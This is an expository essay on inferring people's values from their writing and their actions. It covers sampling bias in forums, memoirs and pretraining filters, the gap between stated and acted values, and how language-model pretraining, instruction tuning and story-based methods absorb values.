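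The selection rates are known here, so a learner could balance the sexes by counting each woman's obituary in the New York Times 7.69 times. But the women whom editors chose were unusual. *Gender Discrimination after Death* reports that in the Boston Globe and the Sacramento Bee in the winter of 1992, the longest obituaries of women were of those related to famous men. With this weighting, a senator's widow would represent seven or eight women, most of whom probably lived very different lives from hers.

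Figures on who gets to publish a memoir are much harder to find. The closest evidence that Gururangan and colleagues offer is a count of Pulitzer Prizes from 1918 to 2016, which shows that white authors won 84 percent and men won 84 percent. But the prizes cover many kinds of writing, and far fewer writers win one than get a publishing contract. They also cite a 2020 survey in which Black people made up 5 percent of the American publishing industry, but that figure describes the people who choose books rather than those who write them. Memoirists are very likely an unrepresentative group, but these numbers aren't enough to calculate weights for them.

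Much of what people post on forums soon disappears. Reagle took the first thousand posts of March 2022 from each of three advice forums and checked them that August.

| Forum | Deleted by the author | Removed by moderators |
|---|---|---|
| r/Advice | 47% | 43% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 43% | 78% |
| r/relationship_advice | 54% | 48% |

Some posts fell into both categories. In a group of technology forums, authors had deleted only 20 percent of posts. Most deletions happened within a week, and many within a day.

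How deletion biases the evidence depends on why people delete their posts. Some of the thirty people Reagle interviewed deleted posts because they had solved their problem, so unsolved problems will be overrepresented in the posts that survive. Some had received hostile replies, so the remaining posters will be those whom the forum treated kindly. Others didn't want the post to appear on their profile, which presumably removes the most embarrassing stories. Moderators' preferences also affect which posts survive. On r/relationship_advice, a program takes down posts that become too popular, so the dilemmas that interested the most readers are among those lost.

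Deletion could even bring a biased sample closer to the truth by chance. Suppose half of the regretful posters in the example delete their posts and a fifth of the contented ones do. Then 60 regretful posts and 64 contented ones remain, and the share with regrets falls from 60 to 48 percent. But a learner that applied the old weights to the remaining posts would put regret at 14 percent.

Researchers can recover some deleted posts from archives that copy them soon after they appear, though the people who took them down may not want strangers to read them. Archives don't correct for changes in a forum's rules. On r/AmItheAsshole, moderators had removed 14 percent of Reagle's sample from March 2018 and 78 percent of his sample from March 2022. Any difference between the dilemmas visible on the forum in 2018 and in 2022 may therefore be due more to changes in moderation than to changes in the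 users.

### What a quality filter keeps

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the web, which is full of advertising and junk, so developers use programs called quality filters to select which pages to keep.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter learns to distinguish approved texts from random web pages by their words, then scores each new page from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the approved texts. These are Wikipedia, books, and pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Many of the Reddit-linked pages come from news sites, and 1 percent of the websites in this group account for 75 percent of its documents.

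To see whose writing the filter scores higher, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from bigger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling the value of local homes raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the measured characteristics of the schools and their surroundings explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores.

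How the filter scores subject and style matters more for learning about values. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The researchers also used the filter to score essays from an English language exam. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience. The examiners' marks made little difference to these scores.

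So the filter tends to remove people's accounts of their own ordinary lives, which are the most useful to a learner. Greater length helps such writing pass, though. Doubling the length of an opinion piece added 9 points, which more than offset the effect of the pronouns.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that not all filters have this preference. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves, and tested ten filters on other pages from the same sites. Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', although the researchers had expected them to favour organisations' polished prose. For example, a set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words, first used for the Gopher model, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'.

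The results for personal blogs depended on the filter. When the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter that favours pages cited on Wikipedia removed 21 percent of pages from a cluster of sites typified by the words "blog" and "like", about twice the average. The Gopher rules removed 19 percent of that cluster, one of their lowest removal rates for any topic. Results for parents also varied. A filter trained on Wikipedia articles removed 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma", while a program for detecting English gave unusually high scores to pages by people who called themselves "mummy". Quality filters that compare pages with reference texts also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

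Losing 20 percent of pages instead of 10 distorts the sample much less than a sixfold difference in posting rates. Several filters in a row could distort it more, but Lucy and colleagues tested each filter on its own. Filtering is also the easiest stage to correct for, because anyone with the program and the original pages can measure exactly what it removes. GPT-3's filter selected pages partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, so the low-scoring pages that got in could be given extra weight. A filter with a fixed cutoff removes every page below it, so the learner has to go back to the unfiltered pages. Outsiders often can't make either correction for commercial models, because developers seldom document their filters in enough detail. The imbalance may affect whose opinions those models express.

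### Posts that no person wrote

Since 2022, a growing share of the writing on forums has come from language models. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for it in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They found little in comments overall, though it peaked in single months at 8.5 percent on r/teenagers and 7.7 percent on r/malefashionadvice. There was hardly any on r/SuicideWatch or r/mentalhealth. To be cautious, they counted a comment only if the detector's confidence was at least 99 percent, and they ignored comments shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which excluded about three quarters of all comments.

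More recent figures are higher. Pangram, which sells AI detection, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had seen on five platforms between April and June 2026. It classed 3 percent of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13 percent of longer ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. It classed 98 percent of replies as human-written. Accounts of a marriage or a career tend to be long, so the 13 percent figure is probably more relevant to them. The advice people receive in replies seems less affected.

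Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores in 2021–22 with those in 2024–25, rather than labelling individual posts. They estimated that the share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in practical advice communities than in hobby ones. For support communities, their central estimates were 3 to 5 points. They say they can estimate only these differences, not the total share. Comments were harder to assess because one of their two detectors could barely distinguish human replies from those written by three of the four language models they tried.

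A modest number of fake posts can distort a weighted estimate, most of all when they imitate people who seldom write, because those people's posts get the most weight. If 30 machine-written posts were added to the 200 in the example, they would make up 13 percent of the total. If all 30 expressed regret, the weighting would count them as 500 additional people and the estimate would rise from 20 to 24 percent. If all 30 expressed contentment, it would count them as 3,000 additional people and the estimate would fall to 15 percent.

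Removing every post that a detector flags as AI-generated would create a new bias. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test of an older, freely available detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, but deleting them all would probably remove a larger share of autistic people's posts than of other people's.

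Many posts are also written partly by a person and partly by a chatbot. A man might describe his divorce to one and publish the version it writes for him. The decision and the facts may be real, so the post can still be evidence of what he did. But if the post calls the marriage "stable" rather than "happy", the learner can't infer much from that, because the chatbot may have chosen the word.

### How surveys, interviews and records select people

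Surveys are an alternative to reading what people choose to write. Pew drew its sample from a list of addresses, so nearly all US adults could be selected, then weighted the answers by sex, race, education and other characteristics. A pollster therefore knows how likely each person was to be invited, while a reader of forums has no comparable information about the people who post. But the pollster doesn't know how likely each person was to reply, and people who regret leaving a profession may not want to answer questions about it.

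This leaves less room for error in a survey than in the posts. Suppose researchers invite a random sample of the 10,000 people to take a survey, 60 percent reply, and 20 percent of those who reply have regrets. If none of the people who didn't reply have regrets, the true share is 12 percent, and if all of them do, it is 52 percent. That range is wide, but the range for the 200 posts was 1.2 to 99.2 percent.

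Commissioned interviews, which some researchers use to build simulations of individuals, produce longer answers but can be just as selective. About 7 percent of the Reddit users Reagle contacted replied. The rate was below 2 percent for users with throwaway accounts, which people create to post something once without linking it to themselves. These users had taken the most care to hide their identity and may have had the most to tell.

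Behavioural records also leave people out. Pangram recorded what people saw, but only for those who had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that such people avoid AI-written posts more than most, so the true figures are probably higher. He is guessing at the direction of the bias, as readers of forum posts also have to.

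Researchers could in principle estimate the missing posting rates by asking a random sample of people who had left the profession whether they regretted leaving and whether they had ever posted about it. Among 1,000 people in the example, they would expect 12 regretful posters and 8 contented ones, which is too few to estimate the rates well. If everyone answered, the same survey would already have measured regret directly, to within about 2.5 percentage points.

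Posts add little to a good survey for estimating how many people hold a view. They are more useful for finding reasons that nobody thought to include in the survey. If several posts mention missing the company of colleagues, researchers can ask a random sample, which will include people who never post, whether they share that reason.

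## When written values and actions disagree

Even people in a perfectly representative sample of writers could write one thing and do another. Stated values are what people say or write that they care about, and acted values are what their choices suggest they care about. A learner can sometimes correct for a gap between the two. If everybody gives half as much to charity as they promise, a learner that knows this can still predict each person's gift. But if people who promise a lot give the same on average as people who promise little, a person's promise doesn't help predict their gift, even when the average promise equals the average gift.

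### Partners, children and plans

Psychologists have closely compared what people say they want in a partner with whom they choose. Eastwick and Finkel (2007), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, asked 163 undergraduates how much they wanted a partner to be attractive, have good earning prospects and be personable (friendly, trustworthy and fun). One to two weeks later, each student went on 9 to 13 four-minute dates, rated each person they met on the same qualities and said how much they desired that person.

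With so many dates, the researchers could estimate how strongly each quality raised a given student's interest, much as Huang and colleagues estimated a driver's weights. The students who claimed to care most about looks were not the ones whose interest depended most on looks. Of 72 correlations between what students said they wanted and what attracted them, two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average.

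Both sets of measurements showed some consistency. A month later, students still gave similar descriptions of their ideal partner, and those who desired the dates they found attractive also tended to feel chemistry with them. In their stated preferences, men gave more weight to looks than women did, and women gave more weight to earning prospects than men did, but neither difference appeared in whom they liked. Attractiveness correlated with interest at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women. The differences were also absent for 143 other people the students were interested in and had typically known for about six months.

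Eastwick and Finkel suggest that the students may have repeated common theories about what people find attractive, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Or they may have filled in the questionnaire calmly and been unable to predict what would attract them in person. But a four-minute date is very different from a marriage, and a study with 163 participants would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1 about three times in four.

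*A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) had 10,358 participants in 43 countries, enough to detect small effects. People rated partners more highly when the partners matched their ideals across 35 traits, with a standardised effect of 0.19. The effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers allowed for how well the partner matched what people in general want. For single traits, the average effect was only 0.04.

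If we pick two people at random, an effect of 0.19 means that the one whose partner better matches their ideals will also rate the partner higher about 56 percent of the time. The figure is about 54 percent at 0.11 and 51 percent at 0.04. So a written list of ideals contains some information about its author, but not much. The effect was about as large among people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so it can't come only from people describing the partner they already have.

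The larger study also found errors that a learner could correct. Both sexes, and especially women, thought attractiveness mattered less to them than it did. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men underestimated it. However, ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* reports an experiment in which men cared more about looks and women more about status when choosing real partners. Students at one university may also differ too little in earning prospects for the differences to matter on a date.

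In 2010 the demographers Philip Morgan and Heather Rackin compared how many children Americans at 24 intended to have with how many they had by about 40, using the same panel that supplied the figures on jobs in the first section. The averages were fairly close, but individuals' predictions were often wrong, with large errors in both directions. If ten women each want two children, and four have two, three have one and three have three, the average is exactly right but most of the predictions are wrong.

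People who wrongly predict how many children they will have may still have reported their wishes accurately. People who were unmarried or childless at 24 were especially likely to end up with fewer children than they had intended. A woman who wanted three children may have had only one because she didn't meet her husband until she was 38.

The psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimate that people carry out their intentions for everyday behaviour, such as exercise, about half the time. In 2006 they reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so changing intentions does change behaviour, but by less. Most of the gap between intentions and behaviour comes from people who mean to do something and don't. People who mean not to do something usually stick to it, so "I'm never going back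 to nursing" is probably a better guide to what someone will do than "I'm going to retrain as a nurse".

### Imagined harm and real harm

The gap can be much larger when one answer sounds more admirable than the other. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 20 people each received £20 and made twenty decisions about electric shocks to another volunteer. For each shock, they could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full pound to cancel it. They could keep whatever was left, and a random draw might multiply it by up to ten. They watched the volunteer's hand on what appeared to be a live video feed, but the video was a recording and the volunteer was working for the researchers. Another 26 people only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

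The people who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Only 7 percent of the first group said they would keep any money, but everyone in the second group kept some. The researchers had also asked 88 other people which group would be kinder, and 74 percent wrongly expected people to keep less when the shocks were real.

The comparison of 7 percent with 100 percent exaggerates the gap. People in the imagined version answered one question about spending the £20 to stop all the shocks, while those in the real version had to pay the full pound twenty times in a row to end up with nothing. This doesn't explain the difference in averages as easily, since participants in the real version paid only about 37p per shock on average. But the two groups were different people, so the experiment can't show whether those who gave the kindest answers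 would have acted most kindly.

In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues brought imagined choices gradually closer to real ones by giving people more detail about the situation. This is encouraging for using written deliberation as evidence, because a woman who writes about leaving her husband knows far more about her circumstances than a questionnaire could tell her.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's words and actions agree. They gave 208 participants imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Some participants then had to decide whether to press a button that would shock one mouse, or do nothing and let five other mice receive the shock. They didn't know the shocks were fake. The rest only imagined this choice, and were about twice as likely to choose not to press. Answers to the earlier dilemmas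 didn't predict who would press the real button, but they did predict how people felt about the decision.

Bialek (2019) disputes the conclusion that imaginary dilemmas reveal little about real ones. The imaginary dilemmas concerned killing people, while the real one concerned shocking mice, and attitudes generally predict behaviour better when both concern the same situation. *Beyond Hypotheticals* describes a later experiment in which 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and shocking a third person instead. They had answered imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, and *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that their answers moderately predicted what they did.

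People's judgements of right and wrong may match their behaviour less closely than their predictions of what they would do. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, had people decide which children in Uganda would lose meals. How the harm came about affected what people judged to be right, but not what they decided. This is further reason to doubt that forum verdicts predict what the voters would do themselves.

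### When the action is the mistake

All these studies treat what people do as the standard for judging what they say. But people's actions can also misrepresent what they want. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian list five conditions that make this more likely. All five can apply to life decisions:

- **Passive choice.** People often keep whatever they get by doing nothing, so someone may stay in a job for ten years without ever having decided to.
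- **Complexity.** It is hard to compare two careers in two cities.
- **Limited experience.** Most people who marry have never been married before.
- **Marketing.** A recruiter can make a job look better than it is.
- **Delay.** When the costs come now and the benefits come later, people put things off.

All of these conditions can apply to someone choosing a career, while few apply to a driver changing lanes. Behavioural evidence is therefore scarcest and least reliable for the decisions where a learner most needs it.

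Retirement saving shows how large the problem can be. In a survey of employees at an American company by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Andrew Metrick, 68 of every 100 said they were saving too little. Twenty-four of those 68 planned to save more within the next couple of months, but only 3 did so within four months. A learner that relied only on behaviour would conclude that nearly all of them were content with what they saved. Their answers may exaggerate how much they wanted to save, but it is hard to believe that only three wanted to save more.

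#### Letting a coin decide

It is hard to tell whether people considering a big change choose well, because those who make the change differ from those who don't. To get round this, Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, used a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin for a recommendation on whether to make a change. He then surveyed them two and six months later. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, on questions that ranged from dyeing one's hair to leaving a spouse. The most popular of the important questions was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses.

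Before the coin toss, people also estimated how likely they were to make the change. Of those who said they were certain to make it, about 80 percent had done so two months later if the coin came up in favour of the change, and fewer than half if it came up against. People predicted their behaviour better on important questions than on trivial ones, but their forecasts were still too extreme.

On important questions, about 56 percent of people did what the coin said, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had ignored it. So people whom the coin told to change were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so than the others. Levitt could then estimate how a change affected the people whom the coin had swayed:

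effect of changing = (happiness if told to change − happiness if told not to) ÷ (share who changed if told to − share who changed if told not to)

For example, if people whose coin toss came up "change" were 0.25 points happier on average, the estimated effect of changing would be 0.25 ÷ 0.12, or about 2 points on a ten-point scale. Levitt's estimate for important decisions after six months was roughly this large, about one standard deviation. He found no clear effect after two months.

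If people judge their options well, those undecided enough to be swayed by a coin toss should end up about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If he is right, a learner will tend to overestimate how much people value the jobs and relationships they stay in.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Most participants had heard of the study through Freakonomics, the blog and podcast associated with Levitt, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They were also undecided and willing to consult a coin, so the result isn't evidence about couples who have never considered separating. Levitt relied on people's own reports of their happiness and, mostly, of what they had done, though some participants had named a friend or relative who could report independently. Judging by those independent reports, people who had followed the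 coin were more likely to answer the two-month survey (about 86 percent, compared with 80 percent of those who hadn't followed it).

The formula also magnifies errors. If happy people were more likely to reply when the coin had told them to change, and this raised that group's average by 0.1 points, the estimated effect of changing would rise by about 0.8 points. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six months, when he found the large effect.

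#### Whether happiness is what people are after

Even if the coin did make people happier, those who would otherwise have stayed put may not have been making a mistake. A man may stay in an unhappy marriage for the sake of his children, and think it worthwhile.

To test whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave 2,699 people pairs of imaginary options in a 2012 paper. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allows plenty of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that doesn't. About 83 percent of the time, people chose the option they thought would make them happier. The exceptions followed a pattern, because people also gave weight to having a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness, beyond the effect they expected these to have on their own happiness.

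These choices were hypothetical, but the same researchers later studied a real one by surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs from the ones that would have made them happiest by their own forecasts. Their forecasts of life satisfaction came closer to matching their rankings than their forecasts of happiness did. It therefore helps that the published version of the coin study (Levitt 2021) reports that people told to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

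### Three views of which to believe

Ruth, an invented solicitor, has written in her diary for six years that she would rather be a teacher. A training course near her home opens for applications every spring, but she has never applied. Whether she wants to teach depends partly on what we think a value is.

#### Actions are the better evidence

Economists have often inferred preferences from choices, following Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference in the 1930s. The argument for doing so when words and actions conflict goes roughly like this:

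1. To value something is, at least in part, to be willing to give up other things for it.
2. Acting on a value usually costs something, while writing about it costs almost nothing.
3. So actions show what a person will give up, and writing usually doesn't.
4. When the two conflict, we should therefore believe the actions.

On this view, Ruth wants to teach, but not enough to give up her salary. The shock experiment supports the second premise, because people were much more generous with imaginary money than with real money.

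But the third premise fails for many of the decisions that matter most. Ruth gives up nothing on the day she fails to apply. She carries on as before, which someone who dreaded the application form would also do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a learner can't tell from behaviour alone which of these explanations is right.

Six years of not applying don't settle whether Ruth wants to teach. Suppose that half the people who want to teach face an obstacle, such as fear or fees, that stops them every year. The probability that someone who wants to teach never applies is then at least 0.5, and for someone who doesn't want to it is at most 1. So the evidence against Ruth wanting to teach can never exceed 2 to 1, however long she goes without applying. Repeated lane changes are much better evidence because each one is a response to a new situation.

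#### What people endorse on reflection is the better evidence

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires, such as that of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he feels that something other than himself made him do it. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should have special authority. He distinguished instead between what moves a person to act and what the person judges worth doing. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby without seeing any value in doing so.

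Both accounts support an argument for trusting what people write after reflection:

1. People can act on desires that they reject.
2. A person's own values are those that he or she accepts on reflection.
3. Writing can record what a person accepts on reflection, and behaviour often can't.
4. So when considered writing conflicts with behaviour, we should believe the writing.

On this view, Ruth values teaching, but fear or habit is keeping her from it. The mouse experiment fits this view fairly well, because people's answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted how they felt about their actions better than they predicted the actions themselves.

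People can reflect and still reach the wrong answer about themselves. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has learned to think this is stealing. After much thought, he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears the letter up, convinced that he will go to hell. An assistant that trusted the letter over Huck's behaviour would have sent it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people like Huck can respond to good reasons even when their considered judgement goes against those reasons.

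A defender of Frankfurt or Watson could reply that Huck hadn't reflected enough, and that with a better education he would have approved of what he did. This is plausible, but we would then need to know what Huck would have written under different circumstances, and nobody has that evidence. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a smoker who underestimates the risks, as Bob may, and leaves open whether a machine should serve what the smoker wants or what he would want if he knew the facts.

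#### Values exist largely in language and social practice

Both of these arguments assume that Ruth's values are inside her, and that her diary and her behaviour are evidence about them. According to another view, many of a person's values depend on a shared language. Charles Taylor developed a version of it in the 1970s, arguing that the way people describe what matters to them partly shapes what does matter to them. One argument for the view is this:

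1. Hunger, cold and other basic drives leave most decisions of a well-fed adult open.
2. People settle many of these decisions with ideas such as loyalty, success or being a good parent.
3. They learn these ideas from other people, mostly through language, and the ideas make sense only within shared practices. Nobody could want to be a good solicitor in a society without law.
4. So what people write is part of what their values consist of, as well as evidence about them.

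On this view, Ruth has partly made herself a teacher in the wrong job by writing for six years that she is one. She now judges her days at the office by that standard, whether or not she ever applies. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether her diary accurately reports a wish that existed before she wrote about it.

The view that the words people use are part of their values explains why people can change their values after reading a book, and why those values often contradict one another. But it makes it hard to distinguish a person's values from those of the people around her. Someone who grows up in a devout town will write about faith in the town's language, whether she would give up a great deal for it or nothing. Repetition can also make an idea seem good by linking it with others that people already approve of, as a lot of propaganda does. On this view, it is unclear how a learner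 could conclude that someone has merely absorbed the words.

In the speed-dating study, male and female students described their ideal partners in the ways their culture would lead one to expect. They kept to those descriptions for a month, but the descriptions had almost nothing to do with whom they liked. A theory that counts these descriptions as the students' values has to explain why the descriptions mattered so little when the students met someone.

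### Reconciling words and actions

None of the three views gives the right answer every time, so a learner should weigh each kind of evidence according to the circumstances. Actions deserve more weight when someone chose repeatedly, knew the alternatives and gave something up. If a man writes that he doesn't care about money but has moved his family four times for a higher salary, the moves are better evidence of what he values than what he wrote. Ruth's case meets none of these conditions, so her diary deserves more weight than the man's writing.

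Beshears and colleagues suggest looking for choices that meet such conditions, including choices people must make actively and choices they make after long experience. Some employers, for example, require new staff to say whether they want to join the pension plan, so that staying out is also a decision.

#### Estimating the bias in each

Transport economists often need to combine words and actions, because they have to forecast how many people will use railways that don't exist yet. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa described how to use people's actual journeys together with what they say they would do. In a simplified version, the same values influence both, but written choices have their own level of noise and their own bias:

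P(real choice) ∝ exp(β₁ × R)
P(written choice) ∝ exp(β₂ × R + b)

As before, R is the value of an option and β the reliability of the choice, while b is the extra appeal of options that are easier to write about than to carry out.

Suppose that 80 percent of people with a certain job offer abroad write that they will take it, but 50 percent go. If both β₁ and β₂ are 1, b is 1.39. If 90 percent of people then write that they will take a better offer, the learner should expect about 69 percent to go. This correction would help if everyone exaggerated by about the same amount. It wouldn't help if β₂ were close to zero, as it seems to have been for individual students in the speed-dating study, because the words would contain almost no information about R.

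The calculation also assumes that people's actions are unbiased. If they are too cautious, as Levitt suspects, the formula for real choices needs a bias s in favour of staying put. The difference between 80 and 50 percent then fixes only the sum of b and s, at 1.39. If s is zero, people exaggerated their interest, and the job abroad is worth no more to them than staying. If b is zero, they meant what they wrote, the job is worth 1.39 units more, and inertia kept some of them at home. More data of the same kind can't settle which is true. An experiment like the coin toss can help, because it gives separate evidence of how people fare when something pushes them to move.

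#### Starting from the reasons people give

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, the computer scientist Enrico Liscio and colleagues propose a method for handling conflicts between people's choices and the reasons they write down. They tested it on a large survey in which people chose between energy policies and explained their choices. They reason that someone who chose a policy because of a value should mention that value in the explanation, so the method gives priority to values people mention over those that only their choices suggest.

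Suppose a woman gives most of her support to a commercial solar park, which the researchers have linked to low cost. She writes, "The village should decide where the panels go." Her choice suggests she cares most about cost, but her explanation suggests she cares most about local control, so the method would move that value up her list. If the conflict is serious, the program can also ask her about it. She might reply that the company has promised the village a vote. In that case, her choice was consistent with her values, and the researchers had misunderstood the policy.

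Liscio and colleagues found that dealing with these conflicts improved their estimates of people's values. However, their strategy for choosing whom to question did not do substantially better than similar alternatives. The choices were also survey answers, which did not commit anyone to living next to the solar park. So the method has been used to reconcile two kinds of statement, but not yet to reconcile a statement with an action that led someone to lose a job or a marriage.

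Written reasons can also explain actions that seem to conflict. In the experiment with human victims, participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third chose differently the second time. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that most of those who switched did so to spread the harm more fairly, so many were probably acting on the same value both times. A learner that saw only the two decisions might conclude that these people had no settled values.

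A learner could test Ruth's reasons in a similar way. If she writes that she can't afford the fees, the learner can watch what she does when the course offers a grant. If she applies, what she wrote in her diary about both her wish and the obstacle was true. If she doesn't apply and starts writing about the long commute, the learner has more reason to doubt that she wants to teach than it had after six years of inaction.

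## How language models absorb this writing

To judge whether Ruth's complaints about the commute mean that she never wanted to teach, a learner has to know how people who write such things usually behave, which one diary can't show. Large language models are an obvious place to look for this knowledge, since their training data includes far more writing about other people's lives than anyone could read. But developers train them in two stages, and the second changes which of the values in that writing appear in a model's answers.

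### From many writers to one adviser

During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, nobody marks which passages express values, but values help with prediction. To predict the replies to the woman whose sister wanted £4,000 for a wedding, it helps to have learned that some people put family first and others put savings first, and where each kind tends to write. In simplified form,

P(reply | post) = sum over kinds of writer of P(kind of writer | post) × P(reply | kind of writer)

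Real models predict text somewhat as if they contained such a list of writers, though they don't. Suppose the post might come from a forum, where 80 percent of replies say to keep the savings, or from a parish magazine, where 30 percent do. If the wording makes the forum 90 percent likely, the model should predict "keep your savings" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the woman adds that she has prayed about it, and this makes the forum only 40 percent likely, the probability of that advice falls to 0.50. A pretrained model's predictions therefore don't express a single opinion about the loan.

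Developers then use instruction tuning to turn the text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers and rate the model's own answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version. In a standard form of this method, the ideal result is

P(answer after tuning) ∝ P(answer before tuning) × exp(rating ÷ τ)

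where a smaller τ means a weaker penalty. Suppose raters score "keep your savings" half a unit above "help your sister", and τ is 0.2. The first answer's probability rises from 75 to 97 percent. A quarter of the original writers would have helped the sister, and their view almost disappears, although the raters only slightly preferred the other one.

Tuning also trains a model to please one audience, its raters, whereas the people whose writing went into pretraining wrote for friends, strangers, children or nobody.

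### What developers disclose

We know roughly what writing some models were trained on. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed the model's sources but didn't describe the two collections of books among them. Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI released for training models, is open, so anyone can search it for posts about leaving a husband, for example. About 3 percent of its tokens come from Reddit and 0.2 percent from out-of-copyright books.

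Developers of the leading commercial models disclose much less, and some of what outsiders know comes from contracts and lawsuits. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024. In 2025 an American judge found that Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of new general-purpose models, but these summaries list large sources and heavily used websites, not individual texts. Developers have very probably trained the leading models on advice threads and memoirs, but outsiders can't tell how many of these texts survived filtering or how often developers repeated them in training. Private diaries must be rare in the training data, because few people publish them.

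Russo and colleagues state that developers train models extensively on r/AmItheAsshole, and they found some indirect evidence for this. To get dilemmas that a model wouldn't connect with the forum, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell posts in neutral language. They then tested three times whether the model thought each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and it linked 92.8 percent of them to the forum at least once. The posts were newer than the model's training data, so it must have recognised the genre rather than the individual posts. But they report no comparison with dilemmas from elsewhere, and the model might link any family quarrel to the forum.

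### Stories as lessons

Some researchers have deliberately tried to teach machines values from writing. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison paid workers to write simple stories about everyday tasks such as collecting a prescription from a pharmacy. A program worked out which events usually happen and in what order, then rewarded a simulated agent for following that order. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly would do best to steal it, but with the rewards from the stories, the agent waits its turn and pays.

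Harrison's technique needed dozens of stories, according to Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, a later project from Riedl's laboratory that uses one. The agent plays a text game in which it wakes up and has to go to work. An ordinary agent heads straight for the exit. The researchers give theirs a short story in which someone eats a Pop-Tart and showers first. A program breaks the story into simple facts, does the same for what has happened in the game, and computes

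reward = game score + α × (new matches with the story) + β × (new discoveries)

The story that the agent is rewarded for matching can skip steps, or mention coffee when the game contains none, and the agent earns nothing for the coffee. This would suit memoirs, which also leave things out. But the reward doesn't represent why the person in the story did anything. If the kitchen contained only toast, someone who understood that the person was hungry would eat the toast, but the agent would earn nothing for eating it because that wouldn't match the story.

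In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic written to teach children good behaviour, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained programs to tell which boy was acting. Their best program, based on Google's language model BERT, got 90.8 percent right on sentences it hadn't seen, compared with 61.4 percent before it had trained on the comic. Twenty people got 81.8 percent. The people may have done worse partly because the researchers asked them to consider whether the behaviour was surprising, which is different from whether it was bad.

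The researchers hoped that such a program could supply a prior, or starting assumption, for learners that have few demonstrations. They tested it on 555 plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for novelists, and it scored 74.1 percent. But their other figures imply that about 74 percent of the plot ideas had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done as well. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.34, which means it had learned only a little that applies outside the comic.

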